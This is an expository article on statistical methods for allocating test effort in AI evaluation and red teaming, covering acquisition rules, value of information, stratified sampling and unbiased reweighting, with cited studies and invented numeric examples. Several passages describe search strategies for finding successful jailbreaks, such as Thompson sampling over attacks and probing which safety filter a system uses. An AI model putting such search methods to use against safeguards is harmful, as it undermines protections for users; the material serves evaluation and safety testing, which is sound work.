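# Adaptive allocation of testing effort in AI red teaming and evaluation

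## What is being measured and what a test budget buys

Adaptive allocation is a way of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which the tester chooses each new test based on the results so far. The usual alternative is to fix the tests in advance, by running every prompt in a benchmark or a random sample of them, and count how often the model fails. With a fixed plan, the tester can spend much of the budget on tests whose outcomes were nearly certain beforehand. An adaptive tester tries to spend it on tests whose outcomes could change the conclusion. The choice matters because the range of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and a single test can cost hundreds of dollars.

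### The parts of a test

In a test, the tester sends an input, called the prompt, to the AI model being tested, called the target model. The prompt usually comes from a pool, a fixed set of candidates. The target model returns an output. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on the next. A judge, either a person or a classifier, decides whether the output counts as a failure. The verdict, called the label, is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

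Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, and a single run shows only whether the model failed that time. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. With the randomness switched off, the model refused 98 of them. But from 50 random outputs per request, they estimated that the number of requests it would refuse more than 95% of the time was most likely 94.

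The failure rate is the share of outputs, over a stated set of prompts, that the judge counts as failures. A different counting rule or judge can change this rate even when the model stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's refusals). The study reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but it used 392 outputs per prompt for the first and only one for the second. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 runs.

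If a model truly fails at rate α, and the judge flags a share t of the real failures and a share f of the harmless outputs, the expected measured failure rate is tα + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models. Running more tests will not close that gap, however the tester chooses them.

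### Benchmarks and red teaming

Benchmark testing runs a fixed set of prompts, normally the same for every model, and reports a rate. Red teaming is a search for failures. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", but Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six well-known exercises and found little agreement on scope or method. The relevant difference between benchmarks and red teaming is their purpose. According to Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), benchmarks measure harms that someone has already defined, while red teams explore unfamiliar harms and help define them.

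The two activities support different conclusions. One confirmed harmful output proves that the model can produce it. The number of failures found in a search is poor evidence of how often they occur, because the searcher picked prompts that looked likely to cause them. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that none exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

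Human red-teamers already allocate their effort adaptively, though without formulas and not always well. Feffer and colleagues describe testers under time limits who kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. This is a sensible way to collect failures but a poor way to learn which kinds of failure exist, and harder areas may get no tests at all.

### Five target quantities

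Whether a choice of test is good depends on the target quantity, meaning what the test is supposed to establish. Five recur in the literature:

- an average failure rate over a stated set of prompts;
- a ranking of several models;
- the set of inputs that fail, for instance all prompts with a failure probability above some threshold;
- the probability of a failure so rare that an ordinary sample will probably contain none;
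- the existence of a failing subgroup, such as a language or topic in which the failure rate exceeds a tolerable limit.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A company is testing a customer-service chatbot, model A, on a pool of 1,000 prompts in four groups. It has run 60 tests of A, and only 10 tests of a rival, model B, on prompts drawn at random from the same pool.

| Group of prompts | Size of group | Tests of model A | Failures |
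|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for improper refunds | 600 | 20 | 6 |
| Attempts to provoke insults | 200 | 20 | 18 |
| Questions with a private document attached | 190 | 20 | 0 |
| Questions in Welsh | 10 | 0 | – |

Suppose the company can run one more test. If it wants A's average failure rate, it should run a refund request. Refund requests make up 60% of the pool and account for over nine-tenths of the estimate's remaining variance, while the Welsh questions could shift the average by at most one percentage point. If it wants a list of failing prompts to repair, it should run another insult prompt, which has about a 90% chance of adding to the list. To rank A against B, it should test B, whose failure rate it knows much less precisely. To estimate how often A leaks a private document, it needs a prompt with a document attached, because no other prompt can trigger the leak. To find out whether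 some group of customers gets a broken product, it should run a test in Welsh.

So a test has no fixed worth. Its information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the target quantity, changes with the question.

### What a random sample settles, and what it costs

Uniform sampling, which gives every prompt the same chance of selection, is the baseline for all adaptive methods. If a tester draws n prompts this way, runs each once and finds that a share p of them fail, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. With 10 failures in 100 tests, the standard error is 3 percentage points and the interval is roughly 4% to 16%. Halving the standard error takes 400 tests, and halving it again takes 1,600.

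*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance behind this formula into a part from which prompts were sampled and a part from the randomness of the outputs. Repeating a prompt shrinks only the output part, so a new prompt improves the estimate of an average more than a repeat that takes the same effort. But a tester who wants to know which prompts fail more than 5% of the time must repeat prompts.

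The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. In DROP, a reading benchmark in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. A red-team pool full of rewordings of one attack is likely to have the same problem.

When the tester sees no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the failure rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other intervals for small samples, including the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one. In their simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 tests.

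When every test passes, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/n, where n is the number of independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Passing 300 tests without a failure therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The bound applies to the set of prompts from which the tester drew at random, so 300 passes on hand-picked prompts do not establish it. A tester who decides when to stop by watching the results needs a stopping rule designed for that purpose.

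Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely models with different failure rates are to produce no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs is 0.77 times as likely to do so as one that fails once in 2,000, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. But a clean result on the same prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, so such benchmarks can still be informative.

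These sample sizes are cheap for short questions with automatic marking but expensive for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. One pass of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, which asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $1,300 for an automated judge. These prices cover one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000.

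Expert labour is harder to price. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for CUAD, a benchmark of 510 contracts labelled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys. For red teaming, Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what subject-matter experts cost them. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests in passing that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year, without a detailed accounting.

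### The adaptive loop and the baseline it has to beat

Adaptive methods differ in their mathematics but follow the same loop. The tester predicts the results of the tests not yet run, scores each test by how useful its result would be, runs the one with the best score, and uses the result to update the predictions. The scoring formula is called the acquisition rule. The predictions often come from a surrogate, a model that takes much less compute to run than the target model.

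Longjohn and colleagues use a simple version without a separate surrogate. They estimate the number of prompts on which some behaviour has a probability above a threshold. Each prompt has a posterior, the probability distribution over its unknown rate of the behaviour given the labels so far. For each prompt, they calculate how much one more output would reduce the variance of the count on average. They run the prompt with the largest expected reduction and use the label to update its posterior before the next round.

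They compared this with round-robin testing, which samples one output for each prompt in turn. On 80 prompts where a judge chose between two models' answers, the adaptive count was fairly stable after the equivalent of 35 outputs per prompt, while the round-robin count was still drifting at 50. They found no significant advantage for the adaptive method on the 100 harmful requests described earlier. The model almost always refused nearly all of those requests, so most prompts needed the same repeated checking and there were few for the acquisition rule to prioritize.

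*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, runs the loop with one surrogate and two acquisition rules. The surrogate predicts a score for an untested prompt from the scores of related prompts and estimates its own uncertainty. To estimate an average, the system picks the prompt that most reduces the variance of the predicted average. To find failures, it favours prompts with a high predicted failure score, high uncertainty, or both. The rule for the average depends on which prompts the tester has already run, not on their results, so the tester can plan a whole batch in advance.

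Once an adaptive loop has steered tests towards difficult prompts, the raw share of failures overstates the average, and the tester has to correct it by reweighting or trust the surrogate. With uniform sampling, the expected share of failures equals the pool's failure rate for any target model, and the tester needs neither earlier results from other models nor a surrogate that might be wrong. Uniform sampling also keeps models comparable, because every model can be tested on the same random sample, whereas an adaptive loop run separately on each may choose different prompts. Sharing the sample also reduces the number of tests needed. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, testing two models on the same prompts halves the variance of the estimated difference between them if their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5.

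The evidence for uniform sampling comes largely from work on benchmark compression, which looks for a small subset of prompts that reproduces the full score. Most of these methods choose the subset once, using the results of earlier models, so they are not strictly adaptive, but they are also meant to reduce the number of prompts needed. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 70 benchmarks. With 10% of the prompts from 44 text benchmarks, uniform sampling gave scores that differed from the full score by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0, 3.3 and 6.8 points for three established selection methods.

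*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that careful selection of questions helped rank models when the test was very small. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, ten well-chosen questions could separate models more than about 4 points apart. Separating closer models often took around 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well.

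The weakness of uniform sampling is that it occasionally draws an unrepresentative sample. *HoloCosm* (2026), another paper on compression, reports substantial differences in quality between ten random draws of the same size. Ling and colleagues trace the problem to the similarity of current models, which tend to do badly on the same prompts. A sample that happens to be too easy raises all their scores together, so testing more models does not average out the error. As a remedy, they draw many random subsets, run a few inexpensive models on a larger random sample, and keep the subset on which those models' scores best match their scores on the larger sample. In the test on text benchmarks with 10% of the prompts, this lowered the average error from 3.2 points to 2.7.

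## What makes one test more informative than another

The result of a test can be hard to predict because the target model's outputs vary from run to run or because the tester does not yet know how often the model fails. More tests reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. An acquisition rule that does not distinguish between the two can use a large budget on tests whose results are unpredictable only because the outputs vary, and may do worse than the random-sampling baseline.

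### Randomness in the output and ignorance of the rate

In an invented example, jailbreak A has caused a failure in 500 of 1,000 tests, and jailbreak B in one of four. A beta distribution, a curve over rates between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b, can represent what the tester knows about each jailbreak's failure rate. If the tester starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, a is the number of failures plus one and b is the number of passes plus one. The posterior is therefore Beta(501, 501) for A and Beta(2, 4) for B. A's failure rate has a 95% probability of lying between 47% and 53%, and B's has a 95% probability of lying between 5% and 72%.

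The chance that the next test fails is the posterior mean, m = a/(a + b), which is 50% for A and 33% for B. A's next label is therefore harder to predict. The variance of that label splits into two parts, where θ is the unknown failure rate and E means an average over the posterior:

m(1 − m) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The term E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance from randomness in the output, or aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the tester knew θ exactly. The term Var(θ) is the variance from not knowing the rate, or epistemic uncertainty, and for a beta posterior it equals m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Epistemic uncertainty makes up 14% of the variance of B's next label but only 0.1% of A's.

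The posterior variance of B's rate is now 0.0317. The next test would change the posterior to Beta(3, 4), with a variance of 0.0306, if it fails, or to Beta(2, 5), with a variance of 0.0255, if it passes. The chance of a failure is one in three, so the expected variance after the test is 0.0272, a fall of about 0.0045. The same calculation for A gives a fall of 0.00000025. By this measure, one more test of B is about 18,000 times as informative as one more test of A.

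### Four acquisition rules

Four acquisition rules recur in the literature, and they disagree about which attack to test next.

| Acquisition rule | Score for attack A | Score for attack B | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome entropy | 1.00 bits | 0.92 bits | A |
| Expected variance reduction | 0.00000025 | 0.0045 | B |
| Information gain | 0.0007 bits | 0.109 bits | B |
| Thompson sampling | 81% chance of selection | 19% chance of selection | Usually A |

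Outcome entropy measures how unpredictable the next label is. For a label with two values, its formula is

h(m) = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

The entropy of a yes-or-no result reaches its maximum of one bit when m is 50%, so a tester who always chooses the test with the highest entropy keeps repeating attack A indefinitely. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) that this rule is sound when every test is equally noisy, because the noise then adds the same amount to every score. The rule fails for yes-or-no labels because their noise depends on the success rate.

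A symbol-recognition experiment in *Synbols* (2020) shows how much of a budget this can waste. In one version of the dataset, 10% of the images contained no symbol, so nobody could predict their labels. A learner using outcome entropy made 68% of its queries on these images, compared with 4% for one using information gain. The two rules performed about equally well on clean images, and simpler kinds of noise, such as randomly wrong labels, did not reveal the problem. Outcome entropy may therefore seem to work well until the pool contains prompts whose results are inherently unpredictable.

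Expected variance reduction is the calculation that favoured attack B. Writing Q for the target quantity, D for the results so far and y for the next label, the score is

Var(Q | D) − E[Var(Q | D, y)]

When Q is a single rate with a beta posterior, this simplifies to m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)². The rule suits a tester who wants an accurate average, but it measures accuracy in absolute terms and so undervalues tests of small rates. Suppose a model has produced insults in 200 of 400 tests and weapons instructions in none of 98. Another insult test would reduce variance by about 1.5 millionths and another weapons test by about 1.0 millionth. The rule therefore favours the insult test, although the tester already knows the insult rate to within a few percentage points and the weapons rate could be almost zero or nearly 3%.

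Information gain replaces variance with entropy:

H(Q | D) − E[H(Q | D, y)]

Here H is the entropy of the posterior, which measures how spread out the posterior is. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) derives information gain from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) applies such measures to choosing data for a learning system. For a single rate, information gain depends roughly on the proportion by which a test narrows the posterior. The information gain is 0.0061 bits for another weapons test and 0.0018 bits for another insult test, which reverses their ranking by variance.

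Computing the formula directly would mean updating the posterior for every possible label of every candidate test. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that a label carries as much information about the rate as the rate carries about the label. When Q is the rate, the score can therefore also take the form

h(m) − E[h(θ)]

The expected information gain from a test is the entropy of its outcome minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the tester knew the attack's success rate. For attack A the two terms are nearly equal, so the gain is close to zero. For attack B they are 0.918 and 0.810 bits, and the gain is 0.109 bits when calculated from the unrounded values. In a model with many parameters, the best-scoring inputs are those on which plausible parameter values give confident but conflicting predictions, so Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active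 learning by disagreement, or BALD.

A tester who chooses tests by information gain can learn a lot about something irrelevant. In the chatbot example from the previous section, nobody had tested the ten questions in Welsh. With uniform priors, one Welsh test would yield 0.28 bits about the failure rate on Welsh questions, while one refund request would yield 0.03 bits about the failure rate on refund requests. But if the tester wants the average failure rate over the whole pool, the refund request would reduce the variance of the estimate about 50 times as much as the Welsh test.

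*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme mathematical example. A learner fits a flexible curve (a Gaussian process) and needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but it takes measurements ever further from that range and from each other. Its information about the whole curve grows without limit, while its information about the range of interest falls to zero. The paper also reports that enlarging the pool made BALD's predictions worse, because a bigger pool gave it more obscure inputs to select. When the pool was messy, BALD could do worse than random selection.

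Their remedy is to measure information about predictions on the inputs that matter. If x is the candidate input, x* is an input drawn from the population of interest and y* is its unknown label, the score is the average over x* of

H(y* | x*, D) − E[H(y* | x*, D, x, y)]

This is expected predictive information gain, an idea that *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces back to MacKay. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models, with the largest advantage when much of the pool was irrelevant. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that BALD sometimes did worse than random selection, while the predictive version improved results reliably. All these experiments involve training a classifier with few labels, so they are most relevant to training a surrogate. For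 an evaluator, the equivalent of x* is a prompt from the set over which the failure rate is defined.

Thompson sampling has a different purpose: to collect as many successes as possible while learning where they are. The statistician William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials. At each step the tester draws one random value from the posterior of each option and chooses the option with the highest draw:

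θ̃ᵢ ~ p(θᵢ | D), then choose the i with the largest θ̃ᵢ

A red-teamer counts a failure by the target model as a success. B's draw exceeds A's about 19% of the time, which is also the probability that B is the better attack. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares the method with a greedy rule that always takes the option with the highest estimate. In its simulation, three options succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. After two early successes with the 70% option, the greedy rule could stay with it forever, because the estimates for the untried options remained at 50%. Thompson sampling kept trying each option that still had a reasonable chance of being the best.

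This makes Thompson sampling useful for bandit search, a family of methods for finding successful attacks, but poor for measurement, since about four-fifths of the next tests would go to attack A, whose success rate the tester already knows. It can even be slow at search. Russo and colleagues describe a problem where one of many options gives a reward, and an additional option never gives the highest reward but reveals which of the others does. Thompson sampling never chooses the revealing option. With 100 options, it would try about 50 on average before finding the right one, though a single test of the revealing option would have identified it. For a red team, the revealing option might be a harmless probe that shows which safety filter a system uses.

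### When a test can change a decision

Information gain does not depend on what the tester will do with the answer. Lindley intended his measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". As MacKay notes, a tester can therefore choose experiments without considering the losses attached to any later decision. This helps when those losses are unknown, and it usually saves computation. But a company deciding whether to release a model can often say roughly how bad its mistakes would be.

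The value of information is the expected fall in the loss from the best available decision. If L(d | D) is the expected loss from decision d given the results so far, one more test is worth

min L(d | D) − E[min L(d | D, y)]

where each minimum is over the possible decisions. A test that cannot change the decision has a value of zero, however surprising its result might be.

In another invented example, a company can either ship each category of behaviour as it is or repair it first. A repair costs 10 units, and shipping without repair costs 1 unit per percentage point of failure rate, so the company should repair any category whose expected failure rate exceeds 10%. Category 1 has failed 59 of 98 tests, which gives a posterior mean of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Category 2 has failed 4 of 54, which gives a mean of 9% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

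Category 1 needs no more tests because it would have to pass more than 500 in a row before its estimate fell below 10%. Category 2 has about a 35% chance of really being above the threshold, and one more failure could change the decision by raising its estimate to 10.5%, while a pass would lower it to 8.8%. Shipping it now has an expected cost of 8.93 units, and testing once before deciding would lower this to 8.88, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 0.05 units. Choosing by outcome entropy would have strongly favored category 1 (0.97 bits to 0.43), and the two categories are almost equal in expected variance reduction.

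The order also depends on how the company combines the categories. If one bad category blocked the whole release, category 1 would already block it, and testing category 2 would have no value until someone fixed category 1.

Severity weights can change the order again. Suppose the company wants to estimate total harm and counts each weapons failure in the earlier example as ten times as harmful as an insult. A weight of w multiplies the variance reduction by w², so the weapons test now reduces variance by 97 millionths, compared with 1.5 millionths for the insult test. Any weight above about 1.3 would have ranked the weapons test first.

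Greater severity can make further testing more or less useful for a decision. If failures in category 2 are ten times as harmful, the break-even failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. The category's rate is almost certainly above that, so the company should repair it without running another test. If weapons failures are equally harmful, their estimated rate of 1%, based on 98 passes, is exactly at the threshold. One more weapons test would be worth about 0.1 units, twice the value of the original test of category 2.

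Calculating the value of only the next test can also mislead. A category with 2 failures in 48 tests has an estimated failure rate of 6% and about a 12% chance of a true rate above 10%. One more failure would raise the estimate only to 7.8%, still below 10%, so no single test can change the decision and the formula gives the next test a value of zero. Three failures in a row would change the decision, so a tester can avoid this problem by calculating the value of a batch of tests.

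Variance reduction and information gain also correspond to particular losses. If the tester has to report a single number and the loss is the square of its error, the value of information equals the expected variance reduction. If the tester has to report a whole probability distribution and the loss is a logarithmic penalty for giving the truth a low probability, the value of information equals the information gain. DeGroot therefore argued in *Changes in Utility as Information* that the distinction between measures of information with and without a decision-maker's preferences is less sharp than it first appears. Ginebra (2007) observes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that statisticians have not agreed on one correct measure. To compare pairs of models, for example, researchers often use another measure, Fisher information.

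### Choosing which prompt to repeat

Longjohn and colleagues use expected variance reduction to choose tests in the study described in the previous section, which counts the prompts on which the probability of a behaviour such as refusal is above a threshold, ν. The group's expanded version, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds two agent benchmarks and a larger set of checks.

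Each prompt has its own beta posterior, and the model treats the prompts as independent. If γ is the probability that a prompt's true rate lies below ν, the prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. The score for sampling that prompt once more is

γ(1 − γ) − [m γ₁(1 − γ₁) + (1 − m) γ₀(1 − γ₀)]

where γ₁ and γ₀ are the updated values of γ after the behaviour does or does not occur. The greedy version uses the posterior mean for m. The Thompson version replaces m with a random draw from the posterior, but still selects the prompt with the largest expected fall in variance, so it does not chase successes as ordinary Thompson sampling does.

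Attacks A and B show why the score is based on the expected fall in uncertainty rather than the present uncertainty. With a threshold of 50%, the tester is less sure about A, which contributes 0.25 to the variance of the count, than about B, which contributes 0.15. But one more test is expected to reduce A's contribution by only 0.00016, compared with 0.012 for B's.

The preference case study compared two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 prompts. The threshold count showed that the judge preferred GPT-4o mini more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano that often on about 20 others. Averaging over all prompts hid these differences and made the models look interchangeable, because the judge preferred GPT-4o mini about half the time overall. In the refusal case study, the posterior for the worst prompt gave a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least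 one harmful request less than 2% of the time. An attacker could get the harmful answer to such a request on almost every attempt.

To measure the savings, Kher and colleagues stored 100 outputs for most prompts, and 20 for each agent task, then replayed each sampling method on them many times. On 27 web-search questions from GAIA, the greedy method needed about 8 runs per question (216 in total) to bring the average error in the count down to 0.5, while equal repeats needed 14 (378 in total). The average saving was 43–44% on the two agent benchmarks and more than 50% on the preference prompts. The greedy method did slightly better than the Thompson version, so deliberate exploration added little here.

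The refusal study showed no saving at a threshold of 95%, but at 80% or less, a few outputs were enough to settle most prompts, and the greedy method saved 54–84%. When both methods had used an average of ten outputs per prompt, the greedy method had a lower error than equal repeats in 22 of 25 combinations of benchmark and threshold. In three of the 25, however, it never reached and held the accuracy that equal repeats achieved with the full budget.

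These savings are in the number of runs needed to approach the posterior computed from all the stored outputs, which may itself be wrong. After an average of ten runs per task, the error relative to that posterior was 3.4 times as large with equal repeats as with greedy allocation on GAIA, and 3.0 times as large on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02 when error was measured against a simple count of the tasks whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold. Kher and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the simple count, which uses 20 runs per task. On the preference prompts, which had 100 stored outputs each, the ratio was about 1.4 by either standard.

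Kher and colleagues keep two systems comparable under adaptive allocation by adding their scores for each prompt and running both systems on the prompt with the largest total. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 outputs per system, this joint rule identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for equal repeats. Greedy allocation for each system separately was right in 92% of runs, but it gave both systems the same number of tests on every prompt in only 6% of runs.

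All these scores depend on the statistical model behind them. MacKay warned in 1992 that information-based criteria assume that the set of hypotheses includes the truth, and that this might be their main weakness. A further experiment by Kher and colleagues, which estimated how often AI judges would give an answer the top score on a five-point scale, shows how a wrong model can do harm. With a flexible model that gave each score its own probability, adaptive allocation matched the final accuracy of equal repeats with 81–88% less budget. A second model assumed that each answer's scores cluster around a single hidden value, which did not fit one judge, Gemma-4-31B, because it tended to give some answers either very high or very low scores. For that judge, adaptive allocation concentrated on the answers that the model described worst, and intervals that should have contained the true count 90%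 of the time did so in only 13–23% of runs.

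## Estimating an average failure rate from unequally chosen prompts

A tester who runs some kinds of prompt more often than others cannot estimate the failure rate just by counting failures. Suppose a pool has two groups of 100,000 prompts each, and the target model fails on 50% of the first group and 2% of the second. The pool's failure rate is 26%. If the tester draws 781 prompts from the first group and 219 from the second, about 395 of the 1,000 tests will fail, so the raw average will be close to 39.5%. Running more tests in the same proportions would make the tester more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

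The remedy for this selection bias is to weight each label by the inverse of the probability of selecting that prompt. A prompt in the first group has about a 1 in 128 chance of selection, so each label from that group stands for 128 prompts. In the second group the chance is about 1 in 457, so each label stands for 457. The failures then represent about 50,000 prompts in the first group and 2,000 in the second, or 26% of the pool. (Importance sampling, a method for estimating rare failures, applies the same correction to a model's random outputs.)

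The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. A single estimate can still be far off, and the likely size of the error depends on the selection probabilities.

### Dividing tests between groups

Drawing a separate random sample from each group is called stratified sampling. If group h makes up a share W of the pool, its labels have a standard deviation σ, and the tester runs n tests in it, the variance of the weighted estimate is

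Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ

The sum runs over the groups, and the formula leaves out a small correction that matters only when the tests use up much of the pool. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that one more test in group h lowers this variance by Wₕ²σₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)]. With 500 tests in each group of the example, an extra test in the first group would lower the variance about 13 times as much as one in the second. The tester should therefore shift tests towards the first group until the two gains are equal. That happens when Wₕσₕ/nₕ is about the same in both groups, which gives the rule

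nₕ ∝ Wₕσₕ

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. It makes the number of tests in each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no label with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.50 for the first group and 0.14 for the second. The first group therefore gets 0.50/0.64 of the 1,000 tests, which is 781, and the second gets 219. The variance is then 0.000102, which is 24% lower than the 0.000135 from an equal split. An equal split would need about 1,320 tests to reach the same variance.

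Stratified sampling provides much of its benefit even when the groups get equal numbers of tests. Uniform sampling from the whole pool would give a variance of 0.000192, and an equal split between the two groups reduces this by 30%. The further gain from Neyman allocation depends on how much the groups' standard deviations differ. If the failure rates were 50% and 20%, the gain would be only about 1%.

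The standard deviation is largest at a failure rate of 50% and falls equally on either side, so a group that fails 98% of the time needs as many tests as an equally large group that fails 2% of the time. If the cost of a test varies by group, the best number of tests for group h is proportional to Wₕσₕ/√cₕ, where cₕ is the cost per test. A group whose tests cost four times as much as those of an otherwise identical group should therefore get half as many.

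The standard deviations needed for the exact allocation depend on labels the tester does not yet have, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats that allocation as an "oracle", a standard for comparison that no tester can use directly. A tester can instead estimate the standard deviations from a few pilot tests in each group. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise from a small pilot made this less efficient than an equal split.

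The result can be much worse when failures are rare. Two pilot tests of a group with a 2% failure rate will both pass 96% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a rule that relies on it will never test the group again. Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with failure rates from 2% to 35%. A greedy rule that relied on the estimated standard deviations had a mean squared error 5 to 79 times the oracle's, depending on the budget. An equal split had a mean squared error 36–49% higher than the oracle's.

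Their own method applies Thompson sampling to the variances. It draws one variance for each group, then tests the group where one more test would help most, given those draws. A group with few tests therefore still gets another one occasionally. In the simulation, the method stayed within about 15% of the oracle.

Morikawa and colleagues also replayed the methods on CivilComments, a set of online comments, to estimate how often a text classifier made mistakes. They divided the comments into fifths by the classifier's confidence, and its error rate ranged from 31% in the least confident fifth to 2% in the most confident. Of 2,000 labels, the oracle allocated 703 to the least confident fifth, Thompson sampling 695 and the greedy rule 1,506. An equal split's squared error was only 21% higher than the oracle's, which limited how much a good adaptive rule could help, while the greedy rule's was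 34 times the oracle's.

Even a perfect Neyman allocation can assign too few tests to small groups and groups that rarely fail, so Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of tests per group when the groups matter for safety or fairness.

### Giving each prompt its own probability

Stratified sampling gives all the prompts in a group the same selection probability. A tester who can predict the result for each prompt might do better by giving each prompt its own probability.

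If exactly one prompt in a pool of four fails, the failure rate is 25%. With a budget of one test and a probability q of selecting the failing prompt, the weighted estimate is 1/(4q) when the test finds the failure and zero otherwise. Its average is 25% for any q above zero, but its variance, (1/q − 1)/16, grows as q shrinks.

| Probability of selecting the failing prompt | Probability of selecting each other prompt | Estimate if the test finds the failure | Variance |
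|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.1875 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 36% | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 250% | 0.5625 |

A good prediction reduces the variance by 86% compared with uniform sampling, and a bad one triples it. In the bad case, the estimates are still right on average over the long run, but the tester usually sees a pass and reports zero, and one time in ten reports an impossible failure rate of 250%.

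With more than one test, the weights have to allow for prompts that the tester has already used and for selection probabilities that change with the results. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solved this for the related problem of choosing training data. Let N be the number of prompts in the pool, M the number of tests, yₘ the label of the m-th test, and qₘ the probability with which the tester chose that prompt from those still untested. The tester already knows the earlier labels, so an unbiased estimate of the pool's average at step m is

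aₘ = (y₁ + … + yₘ₋₁)/N + yₘ/(Nqₘ)

The first term is the exact contribution of the prompts already tested. The second uses the new label to estimate the contribution of all the others.

A simple average of these M estimates is also unbiased, but it gives early labels more weight than later ones, even under uniform sampling. Farquhar and colleagues therefore give the later estimates more weight, in proportion to 1/[(N − m)(N − m + 1)]. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

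estimate = (1/M) Σ vₘyₘ

vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

At step m, N − m + 1 prompts remain, so under uniform sampling qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and LURE is the raw average. A prompt that is more likely to be selected than under uniform sampling gets a weight below 1, and a less likely one gets a weight above 1. The weights also approach 1 as the tester gets closer to testing the whole pool.

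Suppose the tester runs two tests on the four-prompt pool, starting with a probability of 0.7 on the failing prompt and 0.1 on each of the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities after the first test. The first test finds the failure 70% of the time, and its weight of 0.57, averaged over the two tests, gives an estimate of 28.6%. The second test finds it 23% of the time, and its weight of 0.43 gives an estimate of 21.4%. In the remaining 7% of cases the estimate is zero. The average estimate is exactly 25%, and the variance is 0.0054, compared with 0.0625 for two tests chosen uniformly.

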